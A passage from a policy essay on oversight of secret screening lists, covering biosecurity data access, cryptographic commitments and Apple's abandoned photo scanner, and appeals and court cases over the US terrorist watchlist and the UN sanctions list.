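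Microsoft's arrangement with IBBIS also allows for material to be released once the risk has subsided, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the programme permanently. These provisions address a problem that secret lists often have, that nobody has the job or the money to reconsider old decisions.

In July 2026, many of the same researchers used IBBIS again. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) withheld the supplementary data for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* as a potential information hazard and directed requests for it to IBBIS. Neither Microsoft's account nor the later paper reports how many people have applied for access, how many the committee has refused or how long a decision takes. Without those numbers, it is hard to know whether tiered access has allowed much independent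 checking or has mainly kept the data safe.

As with the AI companies' vetting, scientists without a recognised institution may struggle to get access. The confidentiality agreement may prevent a critic who gets access and finds a mistake from publishing the evidence. IBBIS employs at least one co-author of the July paper, so people who want to challenge the paper's findings have to request the data from an organisation that helped produce them. The committee would be more convincing as an independent gatekeeper if it published its refusals, even in summary.

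### Test sets that only some organisations can read

The 1.1 million test sequences that toolmakers used to compare their products raise both risks. The collection labels sequences as dangerous or harmless, which makes it a kind of annotated database, and it also shows where screening tools disagree. According to *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, only qualified organisations can get the data, under licences meant to limit information hazards and help maintain the collection over the long term. Long-term maintenance would be a reason to license even harmless data, so the restriction alone doesn't show how dangerous the collection is.

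The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which owns the test sets, has been more open about how it makes decisions. Any member can propose a change to the rules for labelling sequences, but must support any claim about risk with scientific literature. Members discuss the proposal until no serious technical objection remains, and then vote. By early 2026 they had considered 23 proposals and adopted 22, 18 of them unanimously. Under one adopted rule, genes for ribosomal RNA, which is part of every cell's machinery for making proteins, should not cause a flag. Members then searched the test sets for these genes and corrected the wrong labels.

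James Diggans, who argued for public release in 2019, is one of the paper's many co-authors. That doesn't necessarily mean he has changed his mind. A test set has a narrower use than the database he proposed, and it loses some of its value if toolmakers can prepare for it.

Consortium members can look at an entry while they argue about it, which SecureDNA's customers can't do. So far the members have come largely from synthesis companies, toolmakers and research institutes in North America and Europe. The consortium is recruiting experts from more countries, partly because it needs people who know pathogens found only in certain regions.

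## Checking a secret list with cryptography

A list-keeper can prove some facts about a secret list to people who have never seen it. The proofs rely on a commitment, a short published value that fixes the list's contents without revealing them. If the list-keeper later changes an entry, proofs about the new list will fail when checked against the published value.

### A commitment to four entries

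The usual way to commit to a list is with a hash tree, or Merkle tree. Software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. The list-keeper publishes this value, called the root.

A toy version uses a hash function simple enough to work out by hand. Let the hashes of four entries be 12, 30, 47 and 82. To combine two hashes *a* and *b*, take the last two digits of

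3*a* + 7*b*

| | First pair | Second pair | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 12 and 30 give 46 | 47 and 82 give 15 | 43 |
| List with a new third entry | 12 and 30 give 46 | 53 and 82 give 33 | 69 |

The list-keeper publishes 43. If somebody then replaces the third entry with one whose hash is 53, the root becomes 69.

To prove that the entry with hash 47 is on the original list, the list-keeper supplies only two more numbers, 82 and 46. The person checking combines 47 with 82 to get 15, then 46 with 15 to get 43, which is the published root. The hashes 12 and 30 stay hidden. *Zero Knowledge Identification and Verification of Voting Systems* (2022) gives an example with eight entries, where three hashes are enough. Each doubling of the list adds one more hash, so a list of 2.4 million hashes, as long as GIFCT's, needs 22.

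The toy function has only a hundred possible roots, so a cheat could easily find a different list with the same root. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Entries that are easy to guess, like SecureDNA's short pieces of DNA, need extra protection. A list-keeper can add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

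A list in increasing order also allows proofs of absence. To show that 35 is not on the toy list, the list-keeper proves that 30 and 47 are neighbours, which leaves no room for 35. *An Efficient Dynamic and Distributed RSA Accumulator* (2009) describes a version that commits to each pair of neighbours, so a single inclusion proof is enough. The method works only if the list is in order. A dishonest list-keeper could put 35 at the end, after 82, and still pass it off as absent, so somebody also has to check the order.

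### Apple's safeguards for its photo scanner

Apple planned to publish a commitment of this kind for its 2021 system to find child abuse images in iCloud photos. In its security review of the plan, Apple (2021) accepted that it could not inspect the original images. A child safety organisation might therefore give Apple a wrong hash, either by mistake or because a government had forced it to.

Apple planned to include a hash only if at least two child safety organisations, under different governments, had each supplied it. It would discard a hash supplied by several organisations in only one country. The drawback is that an abuse image known to only one organisation would stay off the list.

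Apple would send the same encrypted list to every user in the world as part of the operating system, and would publish the list's root on a support page. Users could look up the root on their own phone and compare it with the published one. Auditors could visit Apple to check that the list contained only hashes that the organisations had in common. They would not have to see any images, because each organisation would vouch for the database it had sent.

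The last safeguard was that Apple's servers could not decrypt any matches until an account had about 30 of them. Phones would also send dummy results so that Apple could not count the real matches below that threshold. Above it, Apple's staff would look at low-resolution copies of the matching photos before reporting anyone.

Apple chose the number 30 to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. In a test on 100 million photos that were not abuse images, its perceptual hash had produced three false matches. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and a photo library larger than any that existed. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that these figures imply a library size, but doesn't work it out. If false matches are independent and a library has *λ* million photos, the chance of at least 30 false matches is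 approximately

*e*^(−*λ*) × (*λ*³⁰/30! + *λ*³¹/31! + …)

This equals one in a trillion when *λ* is about 5.8, so Apple's threshold would protect even somebody with nearly six million photos.

However, the calculation covers only accidental false matches that are independent of one another. Thirty nearly identical photos of one scene could all match by mistake. An attacker could also create harmless pictures that match entries on the list and get them into somebody's library. Apple planned to catch such forgeries by checking matches with a second perceptual hash on its servers. As Educated Guesswork notes, this works only if the second hash function stays secret, since otherwise an attacker could make pictures that match under both.

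### Objections and withdrawal

Educated Guesswork doubted that the rule about two countries would prevent abuse, because two governments could agree to put each other's images into their databases. It also objected that a list that is the same everywhere can still have entries meant for one country. Apple could put every country's entries on the worldwide list, and its servers could then ignore matches except in the country that wanted them, while the published root would still be correct on every phone.

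Another objection was that users would learn the root of their list from the phone's own software, and a compromised phone could display the right root while using a different list. Researchers could inspect the software Apple distributes, but they could not tell from it what was running on a particular person's phone.

In a passage that 9to5Mac quoted, Apple responded to the fear of planted entries by arguing that they would have no effect unless somebody also told its reviewers which innocent images to flag and coerced them into doing it. This extra step would make an attack harder, but users would have to trust Apple's staff, and no commitment covers their decisions.

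New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* reports that the think tank's technology institute had joined over 90 other civil society organisations in urging Apple to abandon its child safety changes. By early September 2021, within weeks of publishing the safeguards, Apple had postponed the launch. Updates to *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection* record that Apple later dropped the scanner.

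Kamara and colleagues concluded that techniques for detecting content in end-to-end encrypted services undermine key security guarantees of those services. Neither a better list nor better proofs about it would answer that objection. The researchers preferred user reports and analysis of metadata, such as how often an account posts.

### Three proofs for the public

Two years after Apple's announcement, *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposed three ways for the public to check a system like Apple's. Kulshrestha and Mayer had earlier designed a similar scanner and warned against it.

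The first protocol lets outside groups certify the list with digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can make but anyone can check with the matching public key. In a simple version, each group would examine the list and sign its root. Users could then check for themselves that, say, three named charities had approved the exact list on their phones. Under Apple's plan, users would have had to rely on Apple or an auditor to confirm that two organisations had supplied every entry.

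The list-keeper can use an absence proof to show that a particular piece of lawful content is not on the list. This is the most direct protection in cases like the earlier example, where the list included forty opposition leaflets. An inspector's random sample would probably miss them, but the party could ask for an absence proof for each leaflet.

But the party has to know what to ask about, and a proof about one exact hash may not be enough. If the scanner accepts near matches, the list-keeper could add the hash of a slightly cropped leaflet and truthfully prove that the original's hash is absent. With 64-bit hashes and a threshold of six differing bits, about 83 million different entries would match a given leaflet, and a complete proof would have to rule out all of them.

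Absence proofs can also help people evade the monitor. If anyone could request one for any file, a terrorist group could submit each new edit of its film until it received a proof. The group would learn from a refusal that the edit was on the list. The list-keeper therefore has to decide which requests to answer, and critics have to trust that decision.

The remaining protocol ensures that users eventually learn about false positives. Without it, somebody whose holiday photos matched by mistake might never find out that a stranger had looked at them. Notices could also expose a planted entry if many people who had photographed the same leaflet received them and talked to each other. However, the notices would come too late to prevent the intrusion.

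Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing scanning designs. They also acknowledge that technology alone cannot fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it.

### Entries that somebody has to sign

In *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*, Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues at Google (2023) proposed attaching signatures to individual entries. Their design separates the company that runs the monitor from the bodies that identify harmful files, which they call curators.

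Suppose a security firm acting as a curator finds a file that contains malware. It hashes the file, signs the hash and sends the hash and signature to a messaging company. The company combines entries from several curators, encrypts the list and sends it to its users' phones. When a user receives a file, the phone and the company's server check it through a blinded exchange much like SecureDNA's, so the company doesn't learn what the file is.

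If the file matches an entry, the phone decrypts the signature attached to that entry and checks it against the curator's public key. The phone treats the file as harmless if the signature is missing, invalid or out of date. Otherwise it blocks the file or warns the user, without reporting the match to the company or the curator.

The company therefore can't add an entry by itself unless it is also a curator, as the design allows it to be. A stricter rule could require signatures from several curators, and users could choose which curators' signatures their phones accept. Thomas and colleagues also want signatures to expire, so an entry lapses unless its curator renews it. On the US terrorist watchlist, by contrast, a name stays until somebody removes it.

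Users who think a block is wrong can give the file and the signature to a journalist or a judge, who can confirm, without seeing the rest of the list, that the curator listed that file. But appealing this way reveals that the user had the file, so somebody who appealed over a suspected abuse image could be handing over evidence of a crime.

The company also records a commitment to each version of the list in a public log that it can only add to. Outside witnesses can sign the log's current state, so the company can't show different logs to different users. Anyone can then detect if the company quickly switches between lists. Only an auditor with access to the original files can check that the entries are harmful.

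Thomas and colleagues built two versions. One stores the whole list on the phone, and the other keeps it on the server, for lists too long to store on a phone. They measured these costs, using a Pixel 6 Pro for the phone's share:

| | List on the phone | List on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Phone storage | 98 MB per million entries | No permanent storage |
| Phone's computing time per file | 0.17 milliseconds | About 6 milliseconds |
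| Data exchanged per file | 64 bytes | About 103 KB |
| Server's computing time per file | 0.08 milliseconds | 1.4 seconds with about 870,000 entries |

The storage figure assumes one signature per entry. With three, it would be 226 MB, though several signatures can be merged into one. The version that stores the list on the phone is fast enough for everyday messaging, but the server version would be expensive for a popular service.

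Both versions use SHA-256, an exact hash, so anyone can evade them with a trivial edit to a file. The team rejected perceptual hashes for use on phones because researchers had reconstructed pictures from them, forged matches and defeated them with small changes. Exact hashes also make it clear which file a curator signed.

Thomas and colleagues compared their design with eight earlier ones and found that none could prove who had supplied an entry, that everybody had the same list, or that an auditor could reconstruct it. This seems harsh on Apple's design, since Apple had promised to publish a root hash and allow outside audits. The comparison may have considered only Apple's matching protocol, not the safeguards around it. Thomas and colleagues took no position on whether anyone should adopt their design.

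### Making a service use the list it committed to

A published root is of little use if the service checks against a different list. Private set intersection is a family of methods that let two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the others. Ordinary versions don't prevent this problem, because a service can use different lists for different users.

*PICS* (Goel, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that closes this gap. The service publishes a 32-byte commitment to its list and must then prove in each check that its input matches the commitment. In a test with about a million entries, the proofs increased the data exchanged from 76 MB to 144 MB. The total time rose from 21.5 to 29.9 seconds on a fast local network, and from 140 to 258 seconds on a slow connection.

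The guarantee is strongest when the service learns about matches, as in Apple's plan. It is weaker when only the user learns the result, as when a browser checks someone's passwords against a list of stolen ones. The service still can't add entries for a particular user, but it can leave some out, so the user might not learn that a password was stolen.

Goel and colleagues also suggest using inclusion proofs for lists that people want to be on. Under California's Delete Act, residents can ask every registered data broker at once to erase their personal information. An inclusion proof would let a resident check that their name was on the list of requests. Goel and colleagues estimate that committing to a list of all 40 million Californians would take less than five minutes.

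### Which abuses the proofs would reveal

The forty leaflets could reach a list of child abuse images in several ways, and a different proof would be needed for most of them:

| How the leaflets get onto the list | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The company gives some phones a different list | A published root, if those phones report their list honestly |
| The company adds them to everyone's list on its own | Certification by outside groups, or curator signatures |
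| The approving bodies agree to add them | An absence proof, if somebody asks about those leaflets |
| An attacker alters a real abuse image until its hash matches a leaflet's | An absence proof for that leaflet, or notices of false positives |
| The government bans the leaflets and openly widens the criterion | No proof is needed, and none would prevent it |

Signatures prove that several bodies approved an entry, but not that they decided independently. Suppose two organisations each wrongly approve 1% of the harmless images they receive. If they judge independently, both will approve about one harmless image in 10,000. If the second copies a fifth of the first's decisions without looking at the images, both will approve about 21 in 10,000. Organisations that maintain lists of abuse images exchange hashes with each other, so outsiders need to know whether each one looks at the images it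 receives, as the IWF does with those from the police.

Even honest and independent groups would approve the altered abuse image, because they can't look at every other picture with the same hash. An absence proof can rule out matches only with pictures that somebody thought to ask about.

If a government bans the leaflets, the list-keeper can add them under the new criterion. Every phone gets the same list, the approving bodies sign it, and a request for proof that the leaflets aren't on it correctly fails. Users can know what has happened but can't stop it. Goel and colleagues warn that their protocol can't ensure that a committed list contains only abuse images, and recommend audits by governments or non-profit organisations.

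These methods work poorly for AI misuse classifiers. A company could commit to all the numbers inside a classifier to prove that every customer faces the same version. But a classifier has no entries for a curator to sign, and finding out whether it blocks a particular question still requires running it.

### Who uses these methods

As of December 2026, no large monitor appears to offer the public such proofs about its target list. SecureDNA's signed receipts come fairly close, but they don't prove that anyone outside SecureDNA approved the list.

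Large companies use public logs to make their software easier to check. Apple keeps one for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some requests to its AI features. In a statement quoted on the ComputerBase forum, Apple promised to publish every version of the server software and said nobody could remove a release from the log without being detected. It compared the log to the one that helps iMessage users verify their contacts' encryption keys. These logs show which software or keys are in use, which solves part of the problem that critics of the photo scanner raised, but they contain no target list.

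Few people have used the research code either. Scheffler and colleagues wrote theirs for Apple's abandoned system, according to ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects. As of the directory's last check, in January 2025, nobody had updated the code since December 2022.

Computing time is unlikely to hold list-keepers back. Goel and colleagues' software took 18 seconds to commit to about four million entries, which is more than either GIFCT or the IWF has. Certification would be a much bigger job, because outside groups would need legal access to the original images and enough staff to look at them.

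## Auditors, courts and appeals

A cryptographic proof can show who approved a name, but not whether the evidence behind it was sound. Someone has to read the file to judge that. For the US terrorist watchlist, auditors, judges and the officials who handle appeals can sometimes do so.

### What a reader of the files can find

An auditor with access can check whether the evidence in a file meets the reasonable suspicion standard and when someone last reviewed the file. The public can't do this even for a leaked name, because the leaked copy of the No Fly List included no reasons for listing anyone.

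In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general examined 105 watchlist records that had already been through the Screening Center's quality checks and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them. An error could be a wrong or missing detail, so this isn't the share of people who didn't belong on the list. Nobody outside the government could have produced this figure. According to Just Security, the inspector general repeatedly found that the watchlists were "rife with errors".

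From October 2022 to March 2025, GAO audited how agencies nominate Americans to the list and handle their complaints. It made 24 recommendations, including that the National Counterterrorism Center should start reviewing its nominations of Americans every year, and that the Screening Center should monitor whether it reviews the Americans on the list biannually, as it is supposed to. The seven agencies that commented accepted every recommendation addressed to them, but by August 2025 they had completed only one of the 24.

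### What an auditor may publish

PCLOB began its review of the watchlist in 2016 and published it in January 2025. The review took that long partly because the board had too few members to act for parts of those years. Its members can read classified files but can only recommend changes, so most of their influence comes from what they publish.

Agencies refused to let the board publish some unclassified facts. They could do this because government secrecy extends well beyond classification. GAO describes the watchlist itself as "unclassified but sensitive". Just Security reports that the board gave almost no detail about "mitigating information" because agencies cited law enforcement concerns. The term probably means facts suggesting that a person is not a threat. Readers of the board's report therefore can't judge how seriously nominators take evidence in a person's favour.

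GAO finished a restricted report in March 2025, then worked with the agencies until August on a public version. That version leaves out four of the 24 recommendations because the two agencies that received them considered them sensitive. It also leaves out the number of Americans on the list, which PCLOB had published in January. GAO's omitted numbers may have been more detailed, but repeating the published total seems unlikely to have done any further harm.

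The board also called for annual statistics on the watchlist, which would settle some disputes. A yearly count of people added and removed would show, for example, whether the list really shrank in 2024. Totals would hardly help suspects evade monitoring, because no suspect can tell from a total whether he is on the list. Counts for small categories are riskier. If the government reported that it had listed one American for links to a group with three American members, each of the three would have reason to suspect he was listed. Statistical offices routinely avoid this problem by merging or withholding very small counts.

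### A bill that would require the numbers

H.R. 6563, which Representative Joaquin Castro introduced on December 10, 2025, would require the FBI to give Congress two annual reports on the Americans on the list, according to congress.wiki, a website that summarises bills. The reports would give the total, the numbers on the No Fly and Selectee lists, and the number listed under exceptions to the reasonable suspicion standard. They would also break the figures down by suspected organisation and by nominating agency.

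The bill would require the FBI to tell certain congressional committees about any material change to the watchlist or to the separate list for organised crime, and to give them the watchlisting guidance on request. Officials can currently rewrite the criterion without telling Congress. The bill would address that weakness without changing the criterion itself.

congress.wiki argues that the public would benefit through the committees, but a committee can keep what it receives to itself. The site also sets out the costs, which are staff time, possible leaks and the risk of revealing how investigators work.

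As of May 2026, the site recorded no action on the bill after the day Castro introduced it, and the January 31 deadline for the first report had passed. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and a supporter would have to introduce it again.

### An oversight board with one member

PCLOB is meant to have five members. On January 27, 2025, within days of the watchlist report, it announced that the White House had dismissed its chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, along with Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. According to the privacy organisation EPIC (2025), that left only Beth Williams, a part-time member, and the White House had given no reason for the dismissals.

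LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge, Reggie Walton, declared their dismissals void, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported. The government appealed, and that October the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

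The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) ruled for the president in that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on June 29, 2026. According to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*, the ruling gives presidents unlimited authority to dismiss members of independent agencies. The former PCLOB members can still argue that their board is different because it only investigates and advises, while the trade commission enforces the law. The appeals court had apparently not decided that question by mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged it to side with the board.

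Even a complete victory would not by itself get the board working again, because a quorum requires three members. Under Walton's order, Felten could stay no later than January 29, 2026, and Franklin did not join the suit, so only LeBlanc could return. The board would then have two members, LeBlanc and Williams.

The board is still active. Williams spoke for it at a privacy conference in Venice in April 2026, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, and its staff publish reports under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. In April 2026 the staff issued a largely favourable report on Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. Civil liberties groups told Nextgov that a one-member board was neither independent nor what Congress had designed. The board's spokesperson defended the staff's work as professional.

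The staff may be right about Section 702, but with only one member on the board, there is no longer a dissent for readers to consider. When the full board reported on the watchlist, Williams dissented on whether to notify people and her colleagues answered her, so readers could compare two arguments from people who had seen the same files.

The president is also ultimately in charge of the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center. If he can dismiss PCLOB's members at will, the agencies that keep the watchlist and the board that audits them answer to the same person. GAO works for Congress, so the ruling affects it much less, but GAO still has to get most of its evidence from the agencies.

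### The three stages of an American appeal

If an American can't print her boarding pass and the airline won't let her on the plane, she can apply to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which the TSA runs for the Department of Homeland Security. GAO describes up to three stages in the process.

1. Officials check whether her trouble had anything to do with the watchlist. If it did, the Screening Center's redress office reviews her case with the agencies that hold the information about her. She then gets a letter, which may tell her that the government has made any necessary changes to its records but normally does not reveal whether she was on the list.
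2. If she is on the No Fly List, she can ask for more. The government may then confirm that she is on it and, where it thinks this possible, give her the reasons. She can reply with evidence of her own.
3. If she appeals again, the head of the TSA can keep her on the No Fly List, move her to a lower list, take her off altogether or send the case back to the Screening Center.

Only US citizens and permanent residents who were barred from a flight because they are on the No Fly List can go past the first stage of an appeal. An American who is searched before every flight gets the same uninformative letter as someone searched once at random. A foreigner on the No Fly List can't demand the reasons either.

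The procedure depends heavily on the agencies that wrote the entry. They know the evidence best, but consulting them means asking an agency whether its own nomination was a mistake. In the second stage, the traveller can answer only the reasons she is given. If the main evidence is a secret tip from a business rival, she may never learn that she needs to explain the rivalry.

There is also no overall deadline. GAO recommended that the agencies set one, and that the FBI and the intelligence agencies track how long they take to answer.

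Most other routes either send the person back to DHS TRIP or achieve nothing. A Freedom of Information Act request usually produces a reply that neither confirms nor denies that records exist. A member of Congress who asks on a constituent's behalf will prompt a review like the ordinary one. Inspectors general can investigate misconduct, but they can't remove anyone from the list.

### What the appeal figures mean

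Figures from PCLOB and GAO show how few people get far:

| People | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People who complained in 2022 that they were on the watchlist | 370 | 9 were on it |
| Listed Americans who applied in fiscal 2022 | 99 | 34 removed |
| Listed Americans who applied in fiscal 2023 | 169 | 54 removed |
| Americans who asked for reasons (stage 2) | 9 | 1 moved to a lower list, 8 still waiting |
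| Americans who appealed again (stage 3) | 1 | Stayed on the No Fly List |

The last two rows cover December 2021 to September 2023. "Americans" here includes permanent residents.

Only about 2% of the people who thought they were listed were right. Random searches, criminal records and mistaken matches cause much of the trouble that travellers blame on the watchlist. The 361 people who were not listed had nothing to appeal, but the policy of not confirming or denying made it hard to reassure them and gave them no benefit.

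Only nine of the 370 complainants were on the list, but 99 listed Americans applied in fiscal 2022. This is probably because most listed applicants complained about what had happened to them, such as a search or a refused application for faster border checks, without claiming to be on the list.

Of the 268 people in the two yearly rows, 88, about a third, came off the list. GAO found that another nine moved to a lower list and 171 saw no change. People choose whether to apply, so these figures don't show that a third of all Americans on the list shouldn't be there.

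In an invented example, 100 of the 1,300 people on a list are there wrongly. If 60% of the wrongly listed people and 10% of the others apply for removal, 60 applicants should come off and 120 shouldn't. A review that decides every case correctly would remove a third of the applicants, although fewer than 8% of the entries are wrong. In a second example, half of the 1,300 entries are wrong, and the wrongly listed people apply less often than the others, perhaps because it never occurs to them that the government suspects them. If 10% of them and 20% of the others apply, 65 applicants should come off and 130 shouldn't, so the same review would again remove a third of the applicants.

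Both examples also assume that the review is always right. Reviewers who share the nominators' fear of missing an attacker will leave some wrong entries in place. And a removal doesn't prove that the original entry was a mistake, because the person may since have broken with a terrorist group. To get an error rate for the whole list, somebody independent would have to draw entries at random and reread the files, as the inspector general did with 105 of them.

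By the time PCLOB reported, no third-stage review had led to a removal from the No Fly List. This review is the final step in the most elaborate part of the procedure, which includes reasons and replies. The lack of removals is weak evidence of unfairness on its own, because very few people get that far and the government has already decided at least once to keep each of them on the list.

### Matches to the wrong person

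PCLOB also reported that about 41% of the matches that screeners referred to the Screening Center were to the wrong person. These were matching errors, and the list entries themselves may all have been correct. Screeners refer only the few people who resemble somebody on the list, so the rate doesn't apply to travellers in general. The Center's job is to catch these errors before an officer goes further.

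Agencies keep records to prevent some of these mistakes from happening again on the next trip. According to GAO, the TSA keeps a Cleared List of travellers it has confused with suspects and gives them a seven-digit number to enter when they book. Customs and Border Protection creates a record so that its officers don't stop the same person again because of the same mistake.

These fixes work well for people who ask for them, but GAO counted only 21 misidentified Americans among the applicants in almost two years. That count leaves out misidentified foreigners, and other people probably missed a connecting flight, blamed bad luck and never applied.

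### What the courts changed

An FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Stanford doctoral student, on a watchlist by filling in a form incorrectly. The form asked him to tick the lists she should not be on, and he ticked the ones she should be on. In January 2005 police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport, although she was in a wheelchair. She left for Malaysia, her home country, and the State Department revoked her visa. She sued in 2006, and the government resisted for years, partly by claiming that the evidence was secret. The agent learned of his mistake only when her lawyers questioned him in 2013.

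In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014), Judge William Alsup ordered the government to correct its records on Rahinah Ibrahim. By then the government had conceded that she posed no threat to national security. An agent had filled in a form incorrectly, and a colleague could have caught the error by comparing the form with what the agent had meant to do. Establishing this in court took eight years of litigation, which very few people could afford.

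*Latif v. Holder* (2014) affected more people. Thirteen Americans, some of them military veterans, had been unable to fly, and the government would not say why. Judge Anna Brown held that this violated their right to due process. She required the government to tell them whether they were on the No Fly List, give reasons and let them respond. The second and third stages of the present procedure come from that ruling. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), an appeals court accepted the new procedure for the plaintiffs still on the list, even though the government had withheld some of its evidence from them.

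Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents had offered to take him off the No Fly List if he became an informant. He sued in 2013. Three years later the government removed him and asked the courts to drop the case, arguing that he had got what he wanted. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to dismiss the case. It found that the government's promise not to relist him on the information it then had didn't rule out relisting him for the same kind of conduct in the future.

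*Fikre* matters because suing can get somebody off the list. GAO reports that when a DHS TRIP applicant sues over the watchlist, the Screening Center gives the agencies ten days to send updates and then reconsiders the entry. If removal also ended the lawsuit, the government could take people off the list in its weakest cases before a judge ruled, and defend only its strongest. Since *Fikre*, the government has had to show more than a removal to get a case dismissed.

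This has mostly helped people on the No Fly List. In *Elhady v. Kable* (2021), another appeals court rejected a challenge by Americans on the wider watchlist. It held that delays and extra searches were not serious enough to entitle them to be told that they were listed and why.

### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

When Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, sued in the European courts, nobody had to argue about whether he was on the list, because it was public. The UN Security Council had put him on its al-Qaeda sanctions list in October 2001, and the European Union had frozen his assets. Nobody gave him the evidence. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he had had no chance to defend himself. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

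The European Commission sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons and listed him again. In 2013 the court ruled against the EU a second time. It held that the authorities must show that at least one of their reasons has a solid factual basis, and that the listed person doesn't have to disprove them. Judges can examine secret evidence without disclosing it. If the authorities won't produce the evidence, the court decides on what it has and may annul the listing.

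An EU body that withholds its evidence from the judges may therefore lose the entry, while a US agency can often keep an entry after withholding its evidence from the traveller.

The Security Council faced growing doubts about its procedure while the first Kadi case was under way, and in December 2009 it created an Ombudsperson for the al-Qaeda list. Anyone on the list can apply for removal. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, talks to the applicant, and assesses whether the listing has a reasonable and credible basis today, regardless of its basis when the Council made it. Each phase has a time limit.

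At first the Ombudsperson could only report to a committee of the Council's fifteen members, and any one of them could block a removal. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the person comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen members agree to keep them on or one member sends the question to the Council itself. In the office's first decade, roughly three-quarters of the applications that reached a decision succeeded. As a result, more than 50 people and 25 organisations came off the list, including Kadi in October 2012. The committee never overrode a recommendation to remove in that decade.

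Three-quarters is far more than the third of American applicants who came off the watchlist, but the comparison is rough. People under sanctions know they are listed, often have lawyers, and in many cases had been listed since soon after September 11. The UN list also has only hundreds of names. I expect an independent reviewer to remove more people than the nominators would, and the figures are consistent with that but don't prove it.

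The office's weakness is that it can't force a government to share intelligence. If a state refuses, the entry may be removed, as in the European court, but the Ombudsperson may also never see a fact that would have cleared the person listed.

### Four questions to ask of any check

| Check | Who can start it | What the reviewer sees | Can the reviewer order a change? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
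| PCLOB | The board, if it has a quorum | Classified files | No | A report, minus what agencies withhold |
| GAO | Usually members of Congress | Agency records and data on complaints | No | A report, minus what agencies withhold |
| US appeal | A traveller who has had trouble | The government's own file | Yes | Nothing about individual cases |
| US courts | Someone who can show harm | What the government has to hand over | Yes | A judgment, sometimes with parts blacked out |
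| EU courts | Anyone on the sanctions list | What the authorities choose to produce | Yes | A judgment |
| UN Ombudsperson | Anyone on the al-Qaeda list | What governments agree to share | Nearly, since removal is the default | Outcomes, but not the full reasoning |

In the American system, the outsiders who can see the most files can't change an entry. Appeals officials can see the file and change the entry, but they work for the government that made the entry. Judges are independent and can issue orders, but they see one case at a time, years late.

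An American version of the Ombudsperson would fill much of that gap. A reviewer with a security clearance, outside the nominating agencies, could read the whole file and recommend removal. The name would then come off the list after 60 days unless a senior official signed a refusal. The traveller wouldn't have to learn anything secret. After *Slaughter*, however, Congress would have trouble protecting such a reviewer from dismissal if the office were in the executive branch.

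### Lists with no person on them

Lists of hashes or DNA sequences don't contain people's names, so it's less clear who should be able to complain. The person who made a video may never learn that a platform has blocked it. Someone who uploads a copy may notice the block, but doesn't know which entry caused it or which company added it. Courts are also poorly suited to these complaints, because the constitutional right to due process in *Latif* applies to governments, and GIFCT is a private body.

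Audits suit these lists best because they don't need a victim to come forward. An inspector can pick entries at random, including ones that have never matched anything. For terrorist material, GIFCT would first have to arrange for someone to keep the originals.

The UN's default rule would also work well for these lists. A user whose upload is blocked still has the file and could ask an independent reviewer to look at it. If the reviewer found that the file didn't meet the criterion, its entry would lapse for every platform after a fixed period unless the company that added it gave a reason to keep it. At present, a successful appeal restores one post on one platform. The reform would be easier here than for the terrorist watchlist, because a user who has seen the block already knows that something matched, and there is no informant to protect.

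A DNA customer knows when a company is holding an order and can usually say what the sequence does. A panel of biologists could settle most disputes from published papers, and SecureDNA's receipts already record which version of the list a company used. The burden of proof from the Kadi case would work for ordinary entries. If NIST can't explain why a housekeeping gene is dangerous, the gene should come off the list. When the reason is itself an information hazard, the panel could read it without disclosing it to the customer, as with secret evidence in the European court.

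Appeals rarely reveal omissions, which is a bigger problem for lists of dangerous genes than for lists of names. People complain about entries that get in their way, but nobody appeals because a dangerous gene is missing. A procedure that relied on complaints alone would only shorten the list. Somebody also has to look for omissions, for instance by ordering harmful sequences under controlled conditions and seeing which ones get through screening.
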